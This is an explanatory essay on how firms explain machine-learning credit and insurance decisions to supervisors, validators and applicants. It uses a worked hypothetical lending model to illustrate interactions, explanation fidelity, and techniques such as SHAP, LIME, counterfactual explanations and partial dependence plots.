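# Explaining machine-learning decisions to regulators, and the limits of doing so

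## What supervisors ask for when they ask for an explanation

Banks, insurers, trading firms and makers of medical devices use machine-learning models to decide, or help staff decide, things such as who gets a loan, what an insurance policy costs and when to sell a share. All of these businesses answer to a supervisor, a public authority that examines regulated firms and can demand information or action from them. When a supervisor asks why a firm made a decision that a model produced, the firm has to account for the model. That can be difficult because some of the most accurate models are among the hardest to account for.

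A model is a procedure that turns inputs into an output. In lending, the inputs are facts about an applicant, such as income and debts, and the output is often a score. The model's parameters are the numbers that determine how much each input counts, and in what combination. In a traditional scorecard, a person might choose those numbers by hand. In machine learning, a computer finds them by training on records of past loans. It compares the model's outputs with what the borrowers went on to do, and adjusts the parameters until the errors are small. Training can therefore produce a model that counts a recent change of job against an applicant, even though nobody wrote a rule to do so.

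### A refused loan

A hypothetical lender scores every applicant with a trained model and approves those who score 40 or more. A reference applicant with a good income, little debt and a long-held job scores 60. A second applicant, otherwise identical, has a low income (A), high debt (B) and a new job (C). This applicant scores 15, so the lender refuses the loan.

The lender's staff can see how the model gets from 60 to 15 by testing it on made-up applicants who have only some of the three differences.

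| Differences from the reference applicant | Score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60 | Approve |
| A (low income) | 50 | Approve |
| B (high debt) | 50 | Approve |
| C (new job) | 55 | Approve |
| A and B | 20 | Refuse |
| A and C | 45 | Approve |
| B and C | 45 | Approve |
| A, B and C | 15 | Refuse |

A new job lowers an applicant's score by 5 points, regardless of other factors. Low income or high debt alone lowers it by 10, but the two together lower it by 40. Only applicants with both fall below the cut-off.

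### Who is asking

The supervisor, the lender's own validator and the refused applicant might all ask the lender to explain this result, but no single answer would suit all three.

The supervisor's reasons are the broadest. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) gathers them from official documents around the world. The paper comes from the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), the Bank for International Settlements' arm for financial supervision, though its views are the authors' own. FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, has pointed out that people cannot critically assess a result they cannot understand or reproduce. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors worries that an insurer with an opaque model could underprice its risks without noticing until the losses reach its balance sheet. Discrimination against some customers could go unnoticed in the same way.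 Some banks also use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. When the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, first worked out the terms for this, it warned that a "black box" the bank's own staff did not understand well would give no confidence in the estimates.

So a supervisor looking at the invented lender would care less about one refusal than about the loan book. The supervisor would want to know whether the heavy penalty for low income combined with high debt applies to everyone, and whether the scores would still make sense in a recession, when many more people have recently changed jobs. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, FINMA has taken this approach in its closer examinations of AI applications. Its staff looked at what drove the results and how an application behaved under different conditions, to judge whether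 it was plausible and robust.

A validator tests a model on the firm's behalf, independently of the people who built it. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, describes how the guiding principle of US guidance on model risk, issued in 2011 and since replaced, was "effective challenge", meaning criticism of models by independent teams with enough influence to get them changed. A validator therefore needs the documentation, data and assumptions behind a model to look for faults in it. Given the table above, a good validator would ask how many past borrowers had both a low income and high debt. If there were only a few dozen, the 40-point penalty might be an accident of the training data. O'Shaughnessy also notes that the guidance recommended a variety of statistical tests because one is rarely enough, and argues that the same advice suits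 explanation techniques, where several inconclusive results may together support a choice of model.

O'Shaughnessy, drawing on work by Metcalf and colleagues, objects to leaving all this to the developers, because they would then supply the information, judge it and decide what to do about it, with no outside body able to force a change. Leaving it to them would be simpler, though, since they know the model best and engineers designed many of the explanation techniques for them.

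A refused applicant wants a much shorter explanation. US credit law entitles applicants to a statement of the specific reasons for a refusal, and the official commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help them. One purpose, O'Shaughnessy explains, is to let people correct an error in their file or improve their credit. For applicants, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues favour statements such as "your mortgage would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower". Applicants and validators would have little use for each other's explanations, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that most existing requirements do not distinguish between audiences.

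### What the surveys show

The Institute of International Finance (IIF), an association of financial institutions, surveys its industry's use of AI every year with the accounting firm EY. Fifty-six institutions took part in the edition published in 2025 (IIF, 2025). Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that explainability was the top AI issue these firms raised with their supervisors.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's more recent *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* draws on a survey that also included public authorities. Between October 2025 and January 2026, 352 financial firms, 146 sellers of AI products and 130 central banks, supervisors and other public authorities responded. Of the authorities that answered the question, 33% called explainability and interpretability critical to their objectives and another 46% called them important, which in the survey meant one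 important factor among several.

The survey also asked each group to identify the main risks of AI in finance. Among the authorities, 56% chose opacity and lack of explainability, compared with 37% of the firms, the widest gap between the two groups on any risk. But it ranked only fifth among the authorities' concerns, behind data privacy (80%), unreliable outputs (70%) and two kinds of cyber risk. To explain the gap, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggests that firms may not mind being unable to trace a model's logic as long as its outputs are accurate and reliable, whereas a supervisor needs some account of the logic to check compliance and hold anyone responsible.

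Half of the firms said that they used explainability methods, while the rest did not or were unsure. Just over half of the sellers rated their financial clients' skill with such tools as low or non-existent. Respondents volunteered and assessed themselves, relatively many were smaller firms, and the questions covered AI of every kind, from chatbots to credit scoring. The figures are therefore better evidence of a difference in priorities than of how well any lender can explain a refusal.

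### Two words that change places

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which a model's output can be explained to a human, and interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings. Explainability concerns why the model produced an output, and interpretability concerns how it did so. For the refused applicant, an explanation might be that low income combined with high debt pulled the score below 40. Interpreting the model would require following the calculation from the applicant's details through the parameters to the number 15.

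On these definitions, anyone who can follow a model's workings can also explain its outputs, but the reverse does not hold. A short decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, is an inherently interpretable model because its structure explains its outputs. A large neural network passes its inputs through many layers of calculation, and a firm may be able to describe its behaviour without being able to follow those steps. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that both properties come in degrees. A supervisor may therefore find that a model is explainable "to a certain extent", and whether that is enough depends on what the model is used for and who is assessing it.

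The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the two words the other way round. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework that the institute is now revising, explainability concerns "how" a system made a decision, and interpretability concerns "why" it did so and what the output means to the user. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge the clash in a footnote, but it could cause real trouble in an examination. A bank that follows NIST and calls its credit model interpretable is promising a meaningful reason for each score. A supervisor who reads the word in the FSI's sense would expect to be able to follow the model's internal calculations, which is a much stronger promise and impossible to keep for many models.

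Other official definitions do not quite match either. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, has described explainability as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, whereas the FSI puts a model's workings under interpretability. The OECD's definition centres on giving the people affected by a decision information that is easy to understand. In the Cambridge report, Nolens and Lee of the BIS Innovation Hub describe Project Noor, in which the hub is working with the Hong Kong and UK authorities on a prototype that would let supervisors examine firms' models themselves. Participants at the project's workshops complained that they had no common "supervisory language". The Cambridge researchers also find no consensus on the two terms, but they distinguish them roughly as the FSI does.

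### One decision, or the whole model

A local explanation identifies the inputs behind one output, such as the refused applicant's 15, while a global explanation describes patterns that hold across the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues associate global explanations mainly with developers, validators and supervisors, and local ones with customers, but a supervisor who takes up a complaint will also need a local explanation.

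For the invented lender, the table of eight scores is a complete global account, at least for these three differences. Three yes-or-no differences make only eight combinations, but twenty make more than a million, and real inputs such as income take many more than two values, so a table for a realistic model would be too large for anyone to read.

Firms therefore turn to post-hoc explanations, in which a separate technique describes how a trained model behaves. The best-known examples are SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations. Because the technique is separate from the model, its description can be wrong. Fidelity is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does.

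Suppose the lender's analysts test the three differences one at a time. They report that low income lowers the score by 10 points, high debt by 10 and a new job by 5. This is easy to understand, and adding up the penalties reproduces the model's score in six of the eight rows. For the refused applicant, however, the sum gives 35, and the model gives 15. Since both numbers mean refusal, the mistake could easily escape notice. But the analysts' account also implies that after a few more years in the same job the applicant would score 40 and get the loan, when the model's score would be only 20, which still means refusal.

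Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list this sort of inaccuracy first among the limitations of explanation techniques, and also warn that a misleading explanation can look plausible. Plausibility is a poor guide for a supervisor, who usually sees the explanation and not the model. The only way to catch the analysts' error is to run the model on an applicant with both a low income and high debt, and compare the result with the explanation.

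### Explaining and justifying

Even an explanation that describes with perfect fidelity what led to the refusal leaves open whether the lender was right to refuse, or at least entitled to. Showing that requires a justification. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues conflate the two at one point, writing that explaining a model requires "reasoning and justification" for its decisions, but supervisors have good reason to keep them separate.

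For example, the applicant did lose 5 points for being in a new job. Whether that was justified depends on whether borrowers in new jobs default more often, whether the law allows a lender to count this against them, and whether the factor mostly affects young people or recent immigrants. Inspecting the model can't answer these questions. The lender would need repayment records, results for different groups of applicants and legal advice.

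Explanation still helps with justification, because people can only dispute grounds they know about. This was part of the thinking behind the US requirement that creditors give reasons. O'Shaughnessy recounts that in 1976 the Senate expected that having to explain their decisions would discourage creditors from discriminating. An officer at one lender has said the rule forces developers to ask whether they would be comfortable telling the world what they rely on.

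Conversely, the lender might have years of records showing that applicants who score below 40 usually fail to repay, but be unable to say which of their characteristics the model picks up. The records would give it a fair case for its cut-off, but it could tell a rejected applicant very little about why it turned them down.

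## Why a trained model's reasoning is hard to put into words

The hypothetical lender's model is locked, meaning its parameters stay fixed until someone releases a new version, and the lender has a complete table of its scores. Even so, if the refused applicant asked how much their low income counted, there would be no single answer.

Low income alone lowers the score by 10 points, but for someone who already has high debt it lowers it by 30, from 50 to 20. Both figures are correct. The refused applicant scored 45 points below the reference applicant, and the penalties that the analysts found by testing one difference at a time add up to only 25. It also seems fair to count how many points the refused applicant would gain if one difference were removed. The applicant would have scored 45 with a good income, a gain of 30. Removing the high debt would also add 30 and removing the new job would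 add 5, which makes 65 in total. The lender could instead introduce the differences one after another, so that the losses always add up to 45, but the loss assigned to each difference would then depend on the order. Low income accounts for 10 points and high debt for 30 if income comes first, and these figures are swapped if debt comes first.

The cause is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Molnar's *Feature Interaction*, a chapter of an online textbook, defines it as the change in a prediction that remains after counting each input's individual effect. In Molnar's example, a good location adds 50,000 to the predicted price of a small house, and a large size adds 100,000 in a bad location, but the two together add 250,000, which is 100,000 more than the sum of their separate effects. In the lender's model, the combination of low income and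 high debt subtracts an extra 20 points. Any technique that reports one number per input has to use some convention to divide those 20 points between income and debt.

### From eight cases to a billion

The lender can avoid this problem by listing the combination of low income and high debt separately. The score then starts at 60 and drops by 10 for low income, 10 for high debt, 5 for a new job, and another 20 if income is low and debt is high. Those five numbers reproduce all eight scores, so this model can be explained briefly and accurately.

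A table listing a model's output for every combination of thirty yes-or-no inputs would have 1,073,741,824 rows. If each input carried a fixed penalty, 31 numbers would describe the whole table, one penalty for each input and a starting score. But a model may also treat any of the 435 pairs or 4,060 groups of three inputs as a special case. In the worst case, an exact account needs as many numbers as the table has rows.

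A decision rule can be too complex to describe on one page, even if it produces only decisions and no scores. With three yes-or-no inputs, there are eight possible cases and 256 possible rules for marking each case "approve" or "refuse". A sentence or two can describe any of these rules. With thirty such inputs, the number of possible rules has about 323 million digits. The number of different pages that could be written, with 3,000 characters to a page and 100 characters to choose from, has only about 6,000 digits. Almost all the possible rules therefore have no one-page description in any language.

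However, training selects a rule based on regularities in past loans, not at random, and many of the thirty inputs may hardly matter. The count is a reason not to assume that a short, accurate explanation exists, but it can't show whether one exists for any particular lender's model.

### What the parameters look like

A lender that disclosed its neural network itself, instead of a summary that has to leave things out, would tell the applicant very little. A neural network consists of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes on the total, often replacing a negative total with zero. The weights and constants are the network's parameters.

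Suppose the lender's model is a tiny network with three units. Each unit receives the same three facts, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Unit | What it calculates | Refused applicant | Effect on score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Twice low income, plus twice high debt, plus new job | 5 | −25 |
| 2 | The same sum minus 3, or zero if that is negative | 2 | −40 |
| 3 | The same sum minus 4, or zero if that is negative | 1 | +20 |

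Together, the three effects lower the score from 60 to 15, and the same network gives the right score for the other seven applicants. But no unit represents "low income with high debt", although the network as a whole penalises it. Unit 3 is active only for an applicant with all three differences, and it raises the score by 20 to cancel an excess penalty from unit 2. An accurate description of unit 3 would therefore mislead an applicant by suggesting that the lender rewards having all three differences.

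Other networks produce the same eight scores, and one of them is easier to read because it has a single unit for the combination of low income and high debt. Training only reduces the errors, so it does not select for readability.

With three units, a patient reader can work this out with some algebra. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that deep neural networks have several layers and at least thousands of parameters, often more than there are examples in the training data. They conclude that nobody can definitively attribute such a network's output to combinations of its inputs. This is partly a problem with the idea of attribution, because the eight-row table doesn't settle the attribution either, even though everyone can see what the model does.

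Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, observe that researchers who have a network's exact calculation still do not think they understand it. The paper compares this with the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped all the connections in its nervous system, but the map has not been enough to explain how the system works.

### How much a person can follow

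Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that people can understand only about seven rules or nodes (branching points in a decision tree), a claim they take from a 2023 article by Candelon and colleagues that cites cognitive load theory. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, adapted from a *Harvard Business Review* article, makes the claim in nearly the same words.

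Cognitive load theory explains learning by the limits of working memory, and its figure of seven goes back to Miller (1956), *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. The paper concerned how many items, such as digits, people can hold in immediate memory, and how many categories they can reliably use when judging things like the pitch of a tone. It was not about rules. Miller suspected that seven kept turning up through "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

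Cowan (2001), in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory*, calls Miller's seven a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and puts the real limit at three to five chunks. A chunk is anything a person has learned to treat as one item. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) notes that the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. An experienced credit officer might similarly think of "an overstretched borrower" where an applicant sees an income, a debt and a relation between them.

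Halford and colleagues tested interactions directly in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005) by asking people to interpret bar graphs of interacting variables. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three variables and four, and with five, people did no better than chance. The participants were 30 academics, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), so most loan applicants would probably not do better.

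The experiment suggests that readers can consider only about four inputs together. If a penalty depended on five facts at once, few people would grasp it, however clearly the lender wrote it down. This limit does not apply to the number of rules, because anyone can follow one applicant through a large decision tree by answering one question at a time. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (2023) accepts that such trees can, with caveats, remain interpretable at any size. A supervisor who capped models at seven rules would have little evidence for the cap.

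### Three sources of opacity

*How the Machine "Thinks"* (Jenna Burrell, 2016) gives three reasons why people may not understand a model. A firm may keep the model secret to protect it from competitors or from people who would game it. The people who want to understand it may lack the technical training. And a calculation that a computer has optimised over a great many inputs may not match the way humans reason, so even an expert with full access struggles to make sense of it. Burrell gives the example of a network that recognises handwritten digits, which does not break the task into looking for bars, ovals and diagonal lines as a person might.

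Secrecy, lack of training and model complexity call for different remedies. The lender could end the secrecy by publishing its parameters, and a supervisor could make up for a lack of training by hiring statisticians. Neither step would give unit 3 a meaning that the lender could put in a refusal letter. Disclosure rules may therefore do a lot to overcome a firm's secrecy but very little to make a complicated model explainable.

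Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, give a slightly different list of causes: the volume of data, the complicated techniques and the counter-intuitive conclusions. Volume and complexity fit Burrell's mismatch between computation and human reasoning, but counter-intuitive conclusions seem to be a separate problem. Sarid and Ben-Zvi borrow the example of an algorithm that predicts people's taste in shoes from the fruit they buy for breakfast. If that were the whole rule, anyone could state it in a sentence and understand it, but they would lack a justification for believing it.

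### What "cannot communicate its reasoning" might mean

People who say that an algorithm's reasoning can't be communicated could mean that no short account of it would be accurate. They could also mean that an accurate short account exists but nobody knows how to find it, or that the firm has an accurate account but the person who receives it can't check it.

The argument from scale and Halford's experiment both bear on whether a short, accurate account of a model's reasoning exists. If the model's scores depend heavily on many interactions among five or more inputs, there is probably no such account that people could follow. The invented lender's model clearly has one. For models between these extremes, the answer depends largely on how much error the audience will tolerate. An account that comes within two points of the score for 99% of applicants might satisfy a supervisor but still be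 wrong about an applicant who complains. If no adequate account exists, better explanation techniques will not help, and the firm has to accept a partial account or choose another model.

Board games provide the best evidence that an explanation can exist before anyone finds it. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. According to Hewitt and colleagues, nobody has yet worked out the general idea behind that move. They argue that machines form concepts for which people have no words. But they also describe how Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human, and taught them to four grandmasters who had all won world championship titles. So a failure to find an explanation is weak evidence that there is none. Still, a grandmaster who has learned a concept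 from AlphaZero may find better moves without being able to fully explain any one of the program's choices.

Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words for such concepts. They concede that a longer description in ordinary words may be possible for any concept, but expect it to be cumbersome. New words might suit a validator, who has months to learn a model's vocabulary, but would be of little use to an applicant reading a refusal letter. Explanation techniques also face formal limits on what they can guarantee.

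Even a very simple model's decision can be explained in a way that is hard to check. The lender could truthfully tell the refused applicant that low income and high debt together took away 40 of the 45 points. To the applicant, this would look no more reliable than the analysts' mistaken account, in which they took away 20. Supervisors are better placed to check an explanation, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that supervisors may not fully understand a model even when the firm has documented how it works. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* adds that even small, transparent models can be interpreted only by people with the relevant technical and domain knowledge.

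Sarid and Ben-Zvi discuss a related problem, that people often cannot check the prediction itself. Someone can check a facial recognition result by looking at the photograph, but cannot tell whether a loan applicant will default by looking at the applicant. If the lender refuses the loan, nobody can find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. In these cases, giving an independent expert access to the model and the data might help more than rewriting the explanation.

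### Human decision-makers are opaque too

A loan officer who dislikes an applicant might refuse the loan and sincerely blame the applicant's debt. In setting out a view they later dispute, Hewitt and colleagues mention that we accept people's after-the-fact explanations without being able to verify them. If so, it seems unfair to demand more from a model.

The usual reply is that people can answer questions. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) considers a doctor who recommends one treatment while a model recommends another. The doctor could ask a disagreeing colleague to defend their recommendation, but cannot question the model this way, and so has no clear basis for deciding how far to defer to it. A credit officer who would have approved the refused applicant is in the same position.

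Questioning also gives a supervisor something to test. If the loan officer says the debt was the reason, the supervisor can ask whether someone with the same debt and a better income would have got the loan, and then look through past files for such a person. An officer who approved several such people has to explain the difference, and the bank can retrain or discipline an officer whose reasons fail such checks. Giving a reason also commits the officer to treating the next similar applicant the same way.

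But models have some advantages here. The lender can run its locked model on any made-up applicant and get the same score every time, whereas an officer's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what the officer would really do. The lender also remains accountable for what its model decides. A scoring model can't, however, explain the patterns that tests reveal, so somebody else has to find the reasons and may fail. The comparison with people is a good argument against demanding perfect insight into a model, but a weaker one against demanding reasons that others can test.

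Sarid and Ben-Zvi think agencies should give reasons even for accurate decisions, because doing so respects the affected person as someone capable of understanding and responding. On their view, every inscrutable decision has a drawback, although it may be small and greater efficiency can outweigh it. They write about government agencies, which can coerce people. The argument is weaker when applied to a bank, because a refused borrower can usually try another lender, unless most of the other lenders use similar models.

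## Techniques that explain a model from the outside

A lender can run its model on as many made-up applicants as it likes, and most post-hoc explanation techniques do this systematically. They differ in which made-up applicants they use and how they combine the scores, so they suit different questions from a supervisor. Because many need only the model's outputs, a bank can apply them even to a model whose vendor keeps its workings secret.

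### Shapley values and SHAP

The refused applicant scored 45 points below the reference applicant, and low income could account for 10 or 30 of those points, depending on the order in which the lender introduced the differences between them. Shapley values remove this dependence by averaging each difference's contribution over every order. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members according to what each one adds. Lundberg and Lee (2017) based SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on them in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

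The calculation starts from the reference applicant's score of 60, introduces the three differences one at a time, and measures how much the score changes at each step. There are six possible orders for introducing them.

| Order | Low income (A) | High debt (B) | New job (C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | −10 | −30 | −5 |
| A, C, B | −10 | −30 | −5 |
| B, A, C | −30 | −10 | −5 |
| B, C, A | −30 | −10 | −5 |
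| C, A, B | −10 | −30 | −5 |
| C, B, A | −30 | −10 | −5 |
| **Average** | **−20** | **−20** | **−5** |

The averages are the Shapley values. They add up to −45, the whole fall from 60 to 15. Low income and high debt each get 10 points of the extra 20-point penalty for having both.

The usual formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For a model with M inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

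φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

Here S is a set of inputs that does not include i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and f(S) is the score of an applicant who has only those differences. The sum runs over every possible S. An exclamation mark after a number means the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to that number, so 3! is 6, and 0! is defined as 1. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

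The four such sets for low income are no other difference, high debt, a new job, and both together. Their weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and adding low income to them changes the score by −10, −30, −10 and −30. The weighted sum is −20, as in the table.

Lundberg and Lee give a mathematical argument for dividing the points this way. They prove that, among explanations that assign each input a fixed amount and add the amounts up, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. First, the amounts add up exactly to the model's output. Second, an input that is missing from the case gets zero, so "new job" gets zero for an applicant who has held the same job for a long time. Third, if the lender changes its model so that low income makes at least as much difference as before in every combination of inputs, the amount for low income does not shrink.

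This is a good reason to prefer Shapley values to other ways of giving each input one number, but one number per input may still describe the model poorly. Someone who saw only −20, −20 and −5 could not tell that the lender has a special penalty for a combination of inputs, because a model with three fixed penalties of 20, 20 and 5 would produce the same explanation for this applicant.

A supervisor can use SHAP to see how much each input raised or lowered a model's output for one customer, relative to a starting point. Averaging these attributions over many customers, ignoring whether they are positive or negative, ranks the inputs for the whole model. If the lender had one applicant for each of the eight scores in its table, the averages would be 7.5 points for income, 7.5 for debt and 2.5 for a new job.

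Firms may also turn attributions into percentages. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote an example from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors in which an insurer tells a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. For the refused applicant, the percentages would be 44% for income, 44% for debt and 11% for the new job. These figures are easy to read, but they leave out the starting point and are hard to interpret when some inputs raise a score and others lower it.

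### Why the software approximates

To calculate exact Shapley values for a single applicant, the lender needs eight scores if there are three yes-or-no differences and more than a billion if there are thirty. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every model.

Software therefore uses shortcuts. Kernel SHAP, which works on any model, scores a sample of the combinations and estimates all the attributions at once from those scores. Other versions use the structure of a particular kind of model. In a scorecard that multiplies each input by a fixed weight, an input's attribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average, provided that the inputs are independent. Tree SHAP is for models made of decision trees. Deep SHAP works backwards through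 a neural network's layers, combining attributions for small components into attributions for the whole network.

Another difficulty is that most models cannot score an applicant whose income is blank. In the worked example, removing the applicant's low income meant replacing it with the reference applicant's good one. SHAP's original definition instead uses the model's average score for people who share the applicant's remaining characteristics. This average is hard to estimate, so Lundberg and Lee allow the simplifying assumption that the inputs are independent. The software can then fill the gap with other people's incomes, whether or not those people resemble the applicant.

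In lending, this assumption is usually false. Alonso and Carbó (2022), in *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*, call it unrealistic because the variables in credit portfolios are strongly correlated. Filling gaps at random might give someone with a huge mortgage the income of a part-time student. The bank has probably never had such a customer, and the model may never have trained on one, but the explanation would still use the model's score for this person.

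Alonso and Carbó, economists at Spain's central bank, mention grouping as a remedy, which means treating strongly correlated inputs as one. If the lender grouped income with debt, the group would get −40 and the new job −5 in either order. In this case, grouping would also remove the arbitrary split of the 20 extra points, but the explanation would no longer show the applicant the separate effects of income and debt.

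The shortcut used to estimate Shapley values can change the result. In *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, Uddin and Aziz (2026) applied Kernel SHAP and a version of SHAP designed for neural networks to the same fraud-detection network. On a sample of 200 transactions, the two rankings of the inputs had a correlation of only 0.49, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. This comparison doesn't show which ranking was closer to the exact Shapley values, if either was. A supervisor who receives a chart labelled "SHAP values" has good reason to ask which version the firm used and how it filled in the missing inputs.

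### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates a complicated model with a simple one that behaves similarly for customers like the refused applicant. The software makes many altered copies of the applicant's data and runs the lender's model on each. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, to the resulting scores, giving more influence to copies that more closely resemble the applicant. LIME presents the weights in that sum as the explanation.

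In Lundberg and Lee's notation, LIME looks for the simple model g that makes

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

as small as possible. The lender's own model is f, and π is the set of weights for closeness. L measures how badly g imitates f: it squares the gap between the two scores for each copy, multiplies by that copy's weight and adds up the results. Ω is a penalty for complexity, which discourages an explanation with too many inputs to read.

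In the running example, the altered copies are the other seven rows of the table. Suppose the refused applicant has a weight of 1 and each feature changed divides a copy's weight by four, so the reference applicant has a weight of 1/64. With no penalty for complexity, the best simple model starts at 72.8 and subtracts 26 for low income, 26 for high debt and 5 for a new job. It gives the refused applicant 15.8, close to the true 15, but it gives the reference applicant 72.8 when the true score is 60. This larger error is consistent with how LIME should work, since the simple model only has to be accurate near the refused applicant.

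LIME attributes 26 points to low income, compared with SHAP's 20, because it puts most of the weight on copies that still have high debt, and for those copies low income takes off 30 points. If each change to a copy only halved its weight, LIME's figure would be 23.3. Somebody has to choose how quickly the weights fall, and Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual choices are rules of thumb.

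They also worked out which weights would make the same procedure produce Shapley values. The simple model must match the scores of the refused applicant and the reference applicant exactly, and with three inputs the other six rows count equally. Fitting the eight scores under those conditions gives −20, −20 and −5 again. The two techniques are therefore more closely related than they look. LIME concentrates on the neighbourhood of the refused applicant, whereas SHAP covers the whole distance between the refused applicant and the reference applicant.

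In a footnote, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that LIME gives higher weights to risk factors whose alteration leaves the output more similar to the original. In Lundberg and Lee's formula, the weights instead apply to altered copies of the input and depend on how similar each copy is to the original input. Anyone who took the footnote literally would expect LIME to emphasise the factors that make the least difference to the output.

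LIME is most useful to a supervisor who wants to know what a model is sensitive to around a particular case. For instance, an examiner might want to know whether applicants just below the cut-off could get approved by slightly overstating their income. SHAP is less suited to this because it mixes the applicant's circumstances with those of very different people.

### Counterfactual explanations

Neither technique tells the refused applicant what would have got them the loan. A counterfactual explanation does, by finding the smallest change to the applicant's details that leads to approval. If x is the refused applicant and x′ an altered version, the task is to

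minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 40 and x′ being a possible applicant.

The distance d measures how large the change is. The condition f(x′) ≥ 40 requires the change to reverse the decision. The last condition rules out useless advice, such as becoming younger, and combinations of details that no real customer has. The lender has to specify both the distance and what counts as possible.

If d counts how many differences the applicant has to remove, the search begins by removing one at a time. With a good income but still with high debt and a new job, the applicant would score 45 and be approved. Removing only the high debt would also give 45. Removing only the new job would give 20, and the applicant would still be refused. There are thus two smallest changes, and the lender could truthfully say "you would have been approved with a higher income" or "you would have been approved with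 less debt".

To choose between counterfactual explanations, the lender needs a better measure of distance. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of an applicant who earns £30,000 and would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. If the same applicant could also have qualified by paying off £5,000 of debt, measuring distance in pounds would favour repaying the debt. But earning an extra pound and repaying a pound of debt are not equally hard for everyone. The lender might help more by giving both options.

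Counterfactuals also show why an attribution is a poor guide to what a change would do. SHAP assigns 20 points to low income because low income lowers the score by 10 points for someone without high debt and by 30 for someone with it, and SHAP averages the two. The refused applicant has high debt, so a good income would raise their score by 30, from 15 to 45, and get them the loan. If they added SHAP's 20 points instead, they would expect a score of 35 and wrongly conclude that a better income would not be enough.

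The mistake is easy to make because both kinds of explanation might list "low income" first. A lender that wants to tell applicants how to improve their applications should run the model on the applicant's data with the proposed changes rather than infer the answer from attributions.

Counterfactuals can also leave out inputs that affected the score. Neither of the two shortest ones mentions the new job, although it lowered the applicant's score by 5 points. A validator who read only counterfactuals might not notice that the model uses job length. Counterfactuals also treat inputs as separate, but in practice changing one often changes another. Suppose someone with a low income, high debt and a long-held job scores 20. With a good income they would score 50, but if they got that income by moving to a better-paid job, they would score 45. That is still enough for approval, but if the new-job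 penalty were more than 10 points, they would have followed the advice and been refused again.

Finding a counterfactual can take much less computing than calculating exact Shapley values. With thirty yes-or-no inputs, there are 4,525 ways to change one, two or three of them, so a lender could try them all. Inputs such as income can take far more values, so the software needs a more selective search, which may miss the smallest change.

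Counterfactuals are also unusually easy to check. A supervisor could take a hundred refusal letters, change each application as its letter describes, and have the lender rerun the same version of the model. If an application was still refused, its explanation was wrong. No equally simple test exists for a claim that low income "contributed 20 points". The supervisor could also change only an input that should not matter, such as the applicant's sex, and see whether the decision changed. This would detect direct use of that input, but not the use of other inputs that stand in for it.

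### Looking at the whole loan book

Several simpler tools describe a model's behaviour across many customers at once.

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on an input. To test income, for example, a lender takes past borrowers whose outcomes it knows, shuffles their incomes among them, and runs the model again. The more the model's predictions of default worsen, the more its accuracy depends on income.

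Alonso Robisco and Carbo, in *Should we trust the credit decisions provided by machine learning models*, explain that SHAP measures contributions to the prediction, while permutation importance measures contributions to the error. An input that moves many applicants' scores without improving the predictions would rank high on SHAP and low on permutation importance, and a supervisor might fairly ask why the lender uses it.

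A partial dependence plot shows how the average score varies with one input. To plot income, for example, the software gives every applicant the same income, averages the scores, and repeats this for other incomes. With one applicant in each of the eight rows, the average is 52.5 if everyone has a good income and 32.5 if everyone has a low one. The plot shows this 20-point difference, but not that a low income lowers the score by 10 points for half of these people and by 30 for the other half.

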